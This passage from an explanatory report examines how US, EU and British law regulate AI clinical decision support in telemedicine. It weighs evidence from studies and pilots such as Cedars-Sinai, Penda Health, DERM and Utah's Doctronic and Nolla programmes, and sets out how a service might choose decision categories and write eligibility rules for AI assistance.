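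Urgency now counts under the fourth criterion. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when a clinician must act fast, because there is no time to weigh other information. The clinician may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because the software gave no prompt. An alert for stroke or sepsis therefore remains a regulated function. Neither the setting nor a 24-hour horizon decides the matter by itself, though. A physician can take an afternoon to think about a routine renewal, but she cannot wait that long when a tool advises her on a video call whether a patient's chest pain needs an ambulance.

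Faruq and Deoras also list what the FDA recommends so that clinicians can review the basis for the software's advice. The software or its labeling should state the software's purpose, its intended user and the information it needs. It should also explain in plain language how the developer built and tested the software, on what data and with what results. For each patient, it should show the relevant facts and what remains unknown. For the patient on lisinopril, an unknown might be a missing kidney test. The agency warns against giving the clinician too much detail, so the screen should show the missing test at the top and only link to the validation study.

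A language model can meet this criterion if its maker gives the clinician enough information to check its output. The FDA may ask for usability testing when it has doubts, but its staff had no specific tests to recommend.

Under the statute, whether software is a device depends on what its maker intends and enables, so exempt software does not become a device just because a physician approves renewals without reading them. But the FDA also considers how automated the software is, and a product with an "approve all" button would be hard to present as an aid to independent review. A company that is unsure whether its product is a device can ask the FDA in writing through a 513(g) request, or seek feedback through a Q-Submission.

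### Software that advises patients

The exemption covers recommendations to health care professionals, so software that makes recommendations to patients falls outside it. The FDA gives the example of an app that calculates a mealtime insulin dose for someone with diabetes. Medical supervision does not necessarily bring such software within the exemption. When asked about software in an ultrasound device that patients operate under medical oversight, FDA staff answered that it would not qualify if it made its recommendations to the patient. The reason is fairly clear, since the exemption depends on a trained person who can examine and reject the advice.

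Some software that counts as a device can be sold without FDA authorization. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the official page for the guidance, states that the agency's other digital health policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers, and some of those policies exempt low-risk products. Congress also excluded certain administrative and wellness software, such as appointment reminders, from the definition of a device.

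A telemedicine product usually has several functions, and the FDA's criteria apply to each. g-AMIE's draft note goes to a physician, but if the software tells the patient during the interview what she probably has, that is advice to a patient. Cedars-Sinai includes a notice that its list of conditions is not a diagnosis, but it is unclear how much such a notice would change this. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes patient-facing information less directive. It is also looking at long conversations that begin with information and end by directing the patient to act.

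The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices proposes judging risk by what the software does and by the harm a wrong output could cause. It does not determine which functions count as devices, as the law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It also does not match its risk levels to the FDA's three device classes. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. A senior official has promised formal guidance, but Covington thinks it could take months or years.

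There are also few precedents. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Earlier that year, the FDA had given a "breakthrough" designation to at least two generative AI products that draft chest X-ray reports. The designation can speed up review but is not permission to sell. Both products send their drafts to a radiologist.

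### European risk classes and human oversight

European law has no equivalent exemption for software that a clinician can check. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about an individual's diagnosis or treatment is generally a device. Rule 11 of Annex VIII classifies it by the harm those decisions could cause.

| Class under Rule 11 | Software |
|---|---|
| III | Informs diagnostic or treatment decisions that may cause death or irreversible deterioration |
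| IIb | Informs decisions that may cause serious deterioration or surgery; monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger |
| IIa | Informs other diagnostic or treatment decisions; monitors other bodily processes |
| I | All other device software |

Manufacturers of software in Class IIa or higher need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that assesses devices. Most Class I software doesn't need one, but little clinical decision support falls in Class I under Rule 11.

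Read literally, the rule could put almost any decision support software in Class III. For example, lisinopril can seriously harm a fetus, so wrongly renewing it for a pregnant patient might cause irreversible damage. Under European guidance, the class also depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the information influences the decision, which avoids this result. A manufacturer has a better argument for a lower class if it excludes pregnancy from the intended purpose and builds in a check to enforce this. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would move some software down a class, so a manufacturer should check which text is in force.

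The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. An AI system that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

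Article 14 requires human oversight that matches the system's risk, autonomy and context of use, but it does not require a clinician to approve each decision. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for medicine. A service could conceivably satisfy Article 14 with a clinician who monitors the system and can halt it. A service that wants prior review has to find that requirement in national medical law or write it into its own rules.

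These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reported in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, according to a summary by the European Parliament. HaystackID reported in *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* that the later date applies to medical devices. The earlier date may still apply to some remote care, because the act lists emergency patient triage among its stand-alone high-risk uses.

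The AI Act duties could also be reduced before they start. The amendment allows the Commission to limit them where other EU law already imposes similar requirements, and CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* lists medical devices among the areas affected. These changes do not delay the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, and product liability is a separate matter.

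### Britain's current rules and proposed reforms

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The British risk classes have the same names as the EU's but different tests for assigning devices to them. Manufacturers of low-risk devices declare for themselves that they comply, and independent approved bodies assess the rest, according to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026).

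The class of much clinical software depends on whether it allows "direct diagnosis", which generally puts it in Class IIa or above. Software allows direct diagnosis if it makes the diagnosis itself or provides the decisive information for one. A claim that it can support a clinician in diagnostic tasks may also be enough. If members of the public use the software, indicating a likely diagnosis may count. Participants in the MHRA workshop found the term hard to apply to language models. For example, they could not say whether telling someone she is anemic differs in law from telling her that her iron is low.

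The MHRA has been more definite about tools that listen to consultations. Its recent guidance, quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, places products outside the device rules if they are intended only to transcribe or summarize a clinical conversation, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A telemedicine service can therefore use such a tool to write up a video call without a device assessment. If the tool also suggests a diagnosis, the device rules probably apply. TORTUS, which makes this kind of software, has declared its product a Class I device and took part in the workshop to find out when the rules begin to apply.

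A national commission that the MHRA set up in September 2025 has recommended changing much of this. It heard from more than 12,000 people and published its report on September 10, 2026. HTN describes a concern in the report that many AI products reach patients as self-declared Class I devices, which leaves regulators with little understanding of their risks and benefits. The commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device and more scrutiny of some of these products before use.

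MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) also describes the commission's proposal for staged authorization, in which new AI models would start under close supervision and gain fuller permission as evidence accumulated. Monitoring would continue for as long as the device was in use, and the MHRA would get stronger enforcement powers. In a smaller study for the commission, 78 members of the public treated human oversight as a critical condition for using AI in care.

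The commission was advisory, so its report does not change the law. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the page that hosts the report, says a separate response from across government will follow. A service launching now has to classify its software under the 2002 regulations, but it would be sensible to also collect the evidence a staged system would require.

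### One treatment plan under three systems

A hypothetical program for adults with diagnosed high blood pressure reads three clinic measurements, a recent kidney test and a list of current drugs, then drafts a plan to add 5 mg of amlodipine and check again in four weeks. One version of the program sends the plan to a clinician, who can edit or reject it, while another sends the same text directly to the patient's phone.

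| | Plan goes to a clinician | Plan goes straight to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Can be exempt if it offers options and shows their basis | Outside the exemption |
| European Union | Device, Class IIa or higher | Device, with a stronger case for Class IIb or III |
| Great Britain | Probably a device, possibly self-declared Class I | Probably a device; likely Class IIa or higher if it also indicates a diagnosis |

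In the American clinician's version, the inputs cause no difficulty, but offering a single plan might. The FDA gives the example of software that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, which a clinician should review, revise and finalize. The agency will not intervene, on the assumption that only one output is clinically appropriate. High blood pressure often has several reasonable treatments, so the developer would do better to have the software rank amlodipine, a diuretic and a higher dose of the current drug, and show the readings and the guideline behind the ranking.

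The exemption depends on a professional receiving the plan, so software that sends it to the patient instead would lose the exemption. The maker would then probably need FDA authorization, since a change of prescription drug is unlikely to qualify for a low-risk policy. The maker would also need a licensed prescriber, because amlodipine requires a prescription, which FDA authorization of the software would not provide.

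In Europe, the first version is already a regulated device. Rule 11 does not distinguish by who receives the information, so the second version is also regulated. But without a clinician to catch mistakes, the manufacturer would struggle to show that a bad plan could not cause serious harm. Once Article 14 applies, someone would also have to be able to interpret the output correctly and override it, which a patient with no medical training is poorly placed to do.

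The version for British clinicians recommends treatment for a condition that someone else has diagnosed, so its maker might argue that it belongs in Class I and declare compliance itself. Products like this worried the commission. A patient version that adds "your blood pressure is probably high because of your kidneys" indicates a diagnosis to a member of the public. According to the MHRA workshop's report, greater autonomy can itself amount to a new intended purpose, which may require a new classification and assessment. The developer therefore can't treat the switch from clinicians to patients as a routine software update.

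### Whether state-approved prescribing AI needs federal authorization

Utah's agreement with Doctronic suspends only state rules and doesn't require the FDA to be satisfied before the pilot expands, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Nobody has yet settled whether Doctronic needs FDA permission.

Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). They would not tell the reporter whether they had sought FDA permission, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz said "we try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side". Their argument still has some force, because prescribing is a central part of medical practice, Congress has left that practice largely to the states, and Utah has in effect put the software in the practitioner's place.

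Other experts quoted in the same article think Doctronic falls under the FDA's authority because the agency oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions. *States Confront Oversight Of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down*, written by lawyers and published on Mondaq, argues that a chatbot that practices medicine under state law may also be a device that needs FDA clearance or approval. This seems the better reading of the statute, which defines a device by what the product is for and makes no exception for software that a state treats like a doctor.

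In January 2026, the FDA declined to comment on Utah's AI prescription-renewal pilot and described the issue as outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, said the state would look after its own authority and leave the FDA to work out its part. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, thought the agency might defer to the state, as it has over medical marijuana, or might eventually require the product to comply with its rules.

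The August discussion paper is somewhat at odds with the FDA's answer in January. It uses prescribing medication as an example of a fully autonomous function on a risk scale for medical devices, which suggests that the agency could consider itself responsible for regulating such software. But the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page introducing the paper, leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers for the approaches discussed. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts have raised concerns about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

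Doctronic's legal position probably weakens as its pilot advances. While a physician approves every renewal, the company can argue that its software supports a professional and that the FDA's lenient policy on single recommendations covers it. Once the software issues prescriptions that a physician reads only later, or never, no professional receives the recommendation in time to reject it. The same code could then need federal authorization that it arguably did not need before. A company planning that step should first ask the FDA whether it needs authorization.

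## Choosing which clinical decisions are suitable for AI assistance

A telemedicine service has to choose among the uses of AI that the law allows. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less willing to test a use as the potential harm from a wrong answer gets worse and harder to undo. So far, its pilots have excluded emergency care, unstable patients and conditions that need continuous monitoring.

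That rule covers only harm. A service also needs to know whether it can get the necessary information remotely, whether a guideline settles the answer, whether mistakes are discovered, and what patients would do without the service.

### Five tests for a candidate category

An AI that wrongly refuses treatment can do as much harm as one that wrongly gives it. A patient with epilepsy who suddenly runs out of her drug may have a seizure, which is worse than getting an allergy tablet she no longer needs. The worst plausible error matters more than the typical one. Taking lisinopril a little too long seldom does much harm, but the drug can endanger a fetus, so a service can let AI assist with lisinopril prescriptions only if it can reliably identify and exclude pregnant patients.

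A clinician can check whether the information is sufficient by listing everything she would want to know before deciding and noting whether each item would come from the patient's account, a photograph, a record, an examination or a laboratory. If an essential item is missing, the service has to obtain it or exclude the cases that depend on it.

Developers can test the AI against a guideline, and a reviewer can quickly see when the AI has departed from it. For a sore throat, the Centor score gives one point each for fever, swollen or coated tonsils, tender glands in the neck and the absence of a cough. Only a high score supports testing or treating for strep. But somebody has to look at the tonsils and feel the neck, so even a clear guideline can be hard to apply over a text chat.

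Patients notice some mistakes quickly. Someone who took the wrong antibiotic for a bladder infection is usually still in pain a few days later and calls back, but someone with a missed melanoma may feel well for a year. A lack of complaints is almost no evidence that a service is avoiding hidden errors like this, so it has to look for them itself, for example by checking whether patients it discharged were later diagnosed with cancer.

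The fair comparison for AI assistance is the care patients would otherwise get. An AI prescription renewal looks better for a patient who would run out of tablets than for one whose doctor would review her tomorrow. That alternative care can also change once the AI service exists. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026), the Stanford physician N. Lance Downing welcomes anything that keeps people on their long-term drugs. He is less keen on AI renewal becoming the default for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for low-income Americans, while wealthier patients keep longer visits with a doctor.

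The table applies the tests to four candidate decisions. The entries are general judgments that a service's clinicians would have to check against their own patients.

| Test | Prescription renewal | Mild acne | Suspicious mole | Chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a wrong answer | Usually slight, but grave for some drugs and patients | Usually irritated skin or slow improvement | A missed melanoma can spread and kill | Possible death within hours |
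| Information available remotely | Dose and symptoms, but often not recent tests | Most of it, from photographs and questions | Only with a good magnified image | No, because it takes an electrocardiogram and blood tests |
| Guideline settles the answer | For many drugs, once test results are known | Largely | Partly, since only a biopsy confirms cancer | Yes, and the answer is usually urgent assessment in person |
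| Errors come to light | Sometimes late, as with slow kidney damage | Yes, the patient can see her skin | Often only after months or years | Quickly, but perhaps too late |
| Without the service | Missed doses, a wait, or a pharmacist's emergency refill | Shop remedies or a wait | A wait for a specialist | An ambulance or emergency department |
| Suitable for AI assistance? | For selected drugs and recently reviewed patients | Yes, with exclusions | With specialist images and a proven device | Only to recognize the danger and escalate |

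A clinical decision that fails one criterion for AI assistance is unsuitable, even if it does well on another. For example, the guidance on chest pain is clear, but it relies on tests that a patient at home can't have. Software can still help in these cases by recognizing the complaint, telling the patient to call an ambulance and alerting a clinician.

Mild acne is the condition best suited to AI assistance. Utah's pilot with Nolla Health allows the AI to prescribe only creams and gels for it, and excludes some patients, including those who are pregnant.

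Whether AI is suitable for assessing a mole depends on what it is allowed to do. Wrongly referring a patient with a harmless mole leads to an anxious wait and perhaps a small scar, but a patient with melanoma who is wrongly sent home may die. Each case category should therefore name the action as well as the condition, and a service could let AI refer patients well before it lets AI discharge them.

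### Coughs, sore throats and urinary infections

The most useful comparison from real telemedicine visits is by Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*. It covers 461 visits that adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms made to Cedars-Sinai's remote service in June and July 2024. The AI interviewed each patient by chat and recommended a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then saw the patient by video and made the final decision.

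Four experienced physicians later rated both sets of recommendations. They rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77% of visits and the treating physicians' optimal in 67%. They considered 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' potentially harmful, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They judged the AI's recommendations better in 21% of visits, the physician's better in 11%, and the two equal in the rest.

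The AI's advantage was largest for urinary symptoms, where raters preferred it 41% of the time and the physician 9%. For vaginal symptoms, raters favored neither. Raters mostly marked physicians down for leaving out tests, such as a urine culture for a patient with repeated infections, or for departing from guidelines, such as giving antibiotics for a virus. Software can follow rules like these consistently, which is a reason to favor categories with firm guidelines for AI assistance.

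Physicians did better than the AI when the patient's story changed between the chat and the video call, or when seeing the patient corrected the diagnosis. They also sent fewer young, healthy people with COVID-19 to the emergency department unnecessarily. In one case the AI overlooked a history of heart failure in a patient who coughed at night and was breathless lying down, and a category called "cough" will always include a few patients like this.

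These results apply to a selected group of visits. The study included only symptoms for which earlier work had found the AI accurate, which excluded 290 of the 1,023 visits by adults with acute symptoms. The AI also gave no advice when a patient's chance of needing emergency care was neither clearly low nor clearly high, which was the case in 133 (about a fifth) of the 639 visits with eligible symptoms and complete records. Withholding advice in such cases is sensible, but a service that dropped this rule, or added headaches and stomach pain, could not rely on the 77% result.

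K Health, the AI's maker, paid for the study, and its employees took part in the rating. The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI, and nobody followed the patients to see who recovered. The treating physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's advice, and the researchers don't know how many did. So the study compares the AI with physicians, and a service can't use it to estimate how much better physicians do with the AI's help.

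Doctronic ran a similar comparison on its own system. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) examined 500 consecutive urgent care visits from March 2025. Each patient chatted with the AI by text and then saw a clinician by video. The language model GPT-4 compared the two sets of notes. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and GPT-4 rated the treatment plans compatible in 99.2%.

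At Cedars-Sinai, the AI and the physicians agreed in only 57% of visits, but agreement was defined differently in the two studies. Zeltzer and colleagues required the same group of diagnoses, the same drug and dose, the same kinds of tests and the same referrals. Hayat and colleagues asked whether the plans were consistent and safe, allowing for minor differences.

In one of their published examples, a woman had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. The AI ranked a viral infection first and proposed a strep test, with amoxicillin if it was positive. On the video call, the clinician learned that the woman's daughter had been diagnosed with strep a few days earlier, and decided to treat for strep. The model counted the plans as matching, although the clinician's plan was to treat immediately and the AI's was to test first. The AI's note doesn't mention the daughter's illness, which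 helped the clinician decide.

The clinicians also had the AI's note before each visit, which may have drawn them toward its conclusions. A physician reviewed 97 cases in which the top diagnoses seemed to differ and preferred the AI's note in 35 and the clinician's in nine. In most of the others, the diagnoses turned out to be the same or the records weren't sufficient to decide between them. That physician could tell which notes came from the AI. All the authors own shares in Doctronic. They acknowledge that they measured agreement, not accuracy.

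Managed Healthcare Executive reports that these results convinced Doctronic's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely and impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, but none of the results came from a test of renewals. Telling strep from a virus is a different task from deciding whether a three-year-old blood pressure prescription still suits the patient. A service should ask a vendor for evidence on the category of decisions it plans to use AI for.

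### Advice to clinicians in primary care

Two large studies of AI advice in everyday practice come from Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients. The AI reads the record as the clinician types. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow mark if it has advice the clinician may open, and a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge.

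*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports a study in which Penda randomly gave the tool to about half its clinicians and compared 39,849 visits in early 2025. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the AI rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients and 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and helped analyze it.

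Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later tested whether the AI benefited patients in a randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They followed patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the true effect could plausibly lie between 45% lower and 8% higher, so the trial found no reliable effect on treatment failure.

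The study did find better documentation and, in the judgment of experts who reviewed 2,000 visits, better decisions. The odds that the experts approved of the treatment plan were about 70% higher in the AI group. They also considered 92% of a sample of red warnings mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, though clinicians fully followed only a fifth of them. The AI made no clear difference to how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or started treating it.

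The two studies don't really conflict. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever care they receive, so even a real improvement in decisions may barely change a failure rate of 2%. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as death. They also ask which outcome could fairly measure a tool that advises on everything. That question is much easier to answer for a narrow category of decisions. For example, a service that only renews prescriptions for blood pressure drugs can check its patients' blood pressure three months later.

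Telemedicine services should apply these results cautiously because the patients came in person, to clinics with a laboratory and pharmacy, and the 2025 study expressly excluded telemedicine visits. Penda set its AI to give a red warning whenever vital signs were missing, because a clinician needs them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. A nurse in Nairobi can then take the patient's temperature, but a clinician on a video call may have no way to do so. However, both studies used GPT-4o, and newer models would probably give better advice.

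### Images, where AI already acts alone

The NHS already lets AI make some final decisions about possible skin cancer. It uses Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy (DERM), software from the company Skin Analytics. After a doctor urgently refers a patient, staff photograph the mole or other lesion through a dermoscope, a lit magnifying lens, and DERM sorts the images by risk. Some hospitals let it discharge patients whose lesions look harmless without a clinician reading the case, and a dermatologist assesses the others. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that DERM was going live across 18 NHS trusts, the organizations that run hospitals.

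Decisions about suspicious skin lesions are easier to test than most because a laboratory can independently examine the tissue. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* describes DERM's first three months at a hospital in northwest England. Its sensitivity was 95.3%, against 88.5% for dermatologists who saw patients in person, so it missed fewer cancers. Its positive predictive value was lower, at 46.5% against 62.1%, and more than half the lesions it flagged were harmless. Accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cancers is reasonable in initial screening if the clinic has enough dermatologists to see everyone the AI flags. However, doctors seldom biopsy moles that look harmless, so studies that rely on laboratory results may overlook some cancers that both the AI and the dermatologists missed.

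HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports a conference study of autonomous discharge in which Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and colleagues followed 8,391 patients at two hospitals. Of these patients, 86% agreed to let the AI decide. The AI classified 37% of cases at one hospital and 32% at the other as suitable for discharge. After exclusions, the hospitals discharged 31% and 25% on the AI's decision. Between 26% and 29% of patients had a biopsy, compared with 43% in conventional face-to-face care.

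The researchers described missed cancers as rare and found no adverse outcomes in the follow-up they had. The length of that follow-up matters a great deal because the disease can take years to become apparent. A skin care brand owned by L'Oreal partly funded the work.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, changed its position on DERM within a year. Its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before the NHS used DERM. In May 2025, its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allowed the NHS to use it. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, the recommendation is conditional and lasts three years, while researchers gather more evidence on whether DERM works and is worth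 its cost.

NICE also limited which patients a service can let DERM discharge without a dermatologist's prior review. According to Skin Analytics' founder, Daly, in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*, a dermatologist should still review patients with skin types V and VI after the AI has assessed them. These are the two darkest types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how it reacts to sunlight.

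In a press release about the 2026 rollout, Skin Analytics (2026) reported that DERM had been used for more than 250,000 patients and was 99.5% accurate in ruling out cancer. If that figure is a negative predictive value, five of every 1,000 people whom the AI clears have cancer. Whether that is acceptable depends on the type of cancer, since a slow-growing one usually leaves time for a later diagnosis and a melanoma may not. Skin Analytics also estimates, from modeling rather than observed results, that DERM could free 13,500 hours of consultants' time a year in the region.

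In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and tells a primary care office whether to refer the patient. No eye specialist has to read the photographs. In its main trial, which enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, it detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it.

Retinal screening does well on the tests. The photograph contains nearly everything the decision needs, the disease usually develops slowly, and patients return for screening in a year, so a missed case is often checked again. But the patient has to go somewhere with a retinal camera. The facts needed to renew a prescription are scattered, with no single source like the photograph.

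### Where the evidence is simulated or comes from the company

Evidence for AI that conducts a whole video consultation still comes largely from consultations with actors. In Shah and colleagues' simulated visits, the AI co-clinician earned 73% of the marks for its list of possible diagnoses and 82% for its management plan, while the physicians earned 84% and 90%. The AI fell furthest behind on empathy, on checking what patients had understood, and on asking about past illnesses and other symptoms. The tests of g-AMIE were also simulations.

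In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations when AI advised them during the visit, compared with 65% without it. However, the patients were actors working from a script. Real patients can contradict themselves, and changing stories were one reason the Cedars-Sinai physicians had an advantage over the AI.

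Public claims about using AI to assess home photographs of moles come mainly from the manufacturer. In a June press release, Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, a version of DERM certified in Europe to assess skin cancer from an ordinary smartphone picture, without a dermoscope. The NHS results for DERM don't automatically apply to DERM Zero, because the hospitals used magnified images and checked their quality. A telemedicine service that wants patients to photograph their own moles needs accuracy figures based on photographs taken by patients.

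Published evidence on AI advice in remote general medicine is thin. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to August 2026 and found only six that qualified, including the one from Cedars-Sinai. They rated the certainty of the main clinical findings low or very low. In the largest study, which covered 102,059 virtual visits, the clinician's final diagnosis was on the AI's list in 84% of visits, but clinicians could see the list before deciding. One person did all the screening for the review, and the review excluded specialist imaging such as DERM.

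None of the six studies showed that AI reduced unnecessary referrals. In one, 121 clinicians judged simulated telehealth cases of sore throat, and the AI's advice was correct by design. The clinicians' predictions improved, yet they asked for more confirmatory tests than clinicians using the familiar Centor score. A service that expects AI to reduce testing should measure whether it does.

### Whether renewals are routine

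Doctronic's founders argue that prescription renewals are a safe place to start. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, they reason that most prescriptions pharmacies fill are renewals, and that most renewals carry little risk because the patient has already taken the drug. Matt Pavelle, one of the founders, attributes about 30% of the avoidable cost of missed medication to people who can't get a renewal. Downing has reservations about who will end up using such services but agrees about the task itself, saying, "I don't think this is necessarily a risky or even impressive task".

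The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members in internal medicine, disagrees. Making much the same argument as Utah's Medical Licensing Board, it told the board in a letter that prescription renewals are often more complex than they look. Besides side effects and interactions, a physician may have to consider laboratory results, other illnesses, whether the patient actually takes the drug and whether the goals of treatment have changed. The request itself can be a warning, since someone with asthma who keeps asking for a new reliever inhaler may need better treatment, even though each request looks ordinary.

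Pavelle and Downing are right that most renewals end in approval, but the American College of Physicians argues that finding the exceptions takes judgment. In the invented example used earlier, 950 of 1,000 requests were safe to renew, so software that approved every request would have been right 95% of the time but caught none of the 50 unsafe ones. The College therefore doesn't accept high agreement with physicians as proof of safety. It wants independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or works less well for some groups of patients.

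The most useful evidence would be a count of how often a proper reassessment changes the prescription, for each drug and each interval since the last review. Neither the College's letter nor Pavelle's argument includes one. Without it, the most defensible position is that a renewal is routine only for certain drugs, and only for a limited time after a clinician last reviewed the patient. There may be little left to decide if the patient on lisinopril had a normal kidney test and a good blood pressure reading two months ago. But if nobody has tested her kidneys in three years, a clinician should see that before anyone renews the drug.

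Utah's pilots partly reflect this, because they limit how many times a patient can renew a drug before having to see a clinician. But Pavelle said that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their own doctors about renewals, although the dispensing record will show them. A doctor who doesn't know that a patient is still getting a drug is less likely to notice when it is no longer suitable, so mistakes will take longer to discover.

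Published evidence on AI prescription renewals is hard to find. Doctronic's study dealt with other complaints, and the early figures from the Utah pilot measure agreement. This doesn't mean AI renewal is unsafe, but a service that offers it relies mostly on the choice of drugs and on prior review.

### Whether the AI needs the patient's full record

One safeguard against the danger that a patient leaves out important facts is to require her medical record. In a May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered three options for Doctronic. The strictest would allow an AI renewal only if the company could retrieve the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment to create a new record. The loosest would leave the pilot unchanged.

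The office recommended the middle option. On the patient's first or second visit, Doctronic would have to recommend that she share her record or book the free appointment. If she declined, the company would ask why and could still renew the prescription.

It gave three reasons. First, the list of eligible drugs already excludes those for which the record matters most, so requiring the record would add only a little safety. Second, many ordinary renewals happen without a full record. Third, the pilot would produce useful data, including patients' reasons for declining, while a strict rule would shut out many people who have no regular doctor.

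The argument about the drug list is weaker than it looks, because the same memorandum proposes laboratory requirements for several drugs still on the list. For chlorthalidone, which lowers blood pressure, it proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, it would require current laboratory values on file. It also mentions kidney function as relevant to blood pressure drugs that the kidneys clear, and lisinopril is one of them.

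The comparison with ordinary care is a stronger argument. Telehealth companies have renewed prescriptions for years without seeing old records, and it would be odd to demand more of Doctronic. But a doctor handling requests in her own practice can usually open the chart when something looks wrong, which Doctronic's AI can't do unless it has the patient's record.

The office may also have overstated how many people the strict option would exclude. A patient with no regular doctor could still have qualified through the free appointment. Doctronic would probably bear the greater cost, because it would have to supply the clinicians. One appointment wouldn't recover old laboratory results or another doctor's notes, but the clinician could ask about them and order a new test.

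The supervised phase of a pilot offers a fairly simple way to test whether renewals without a record are less safe, which asking patients why they decline to share their records won't show. For a sample of requests, the reviewing physician could first decide from the AI's summary alone, then open the full record and decide again. If the record almost never changed her decision for one drug, the service could reasonably stop requiring it for that drug. If it changed one decision in 20 for another, the service should require the record or leave that drug off the list.

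## Writing the rules that keep cases inside the category

A category such as "mild to moderate acne in adults" is clear enough for a dermatologist, but software needs rules it can apply to one patient's answers, photographs and records. The rules have to define which patients are eligible, which conditions and severities are included, and which actions the AI may take. They also have to include hard stops, which are fixed rules that prevent the AI from continuing with a case, and specify where the stopped cases go.

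### Turning Nolla Health's category into rules

Nolla Health's acne pilot needs tighter rules than Utah's renewal pilots because the AI can start treatment. A renewal rests partly on the original prescriber's judgment, but a new acne patient may never have seen a doctor about their skin. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Zach Boyd of Utah's AI policy office described acne as very common and comparatively low risk.

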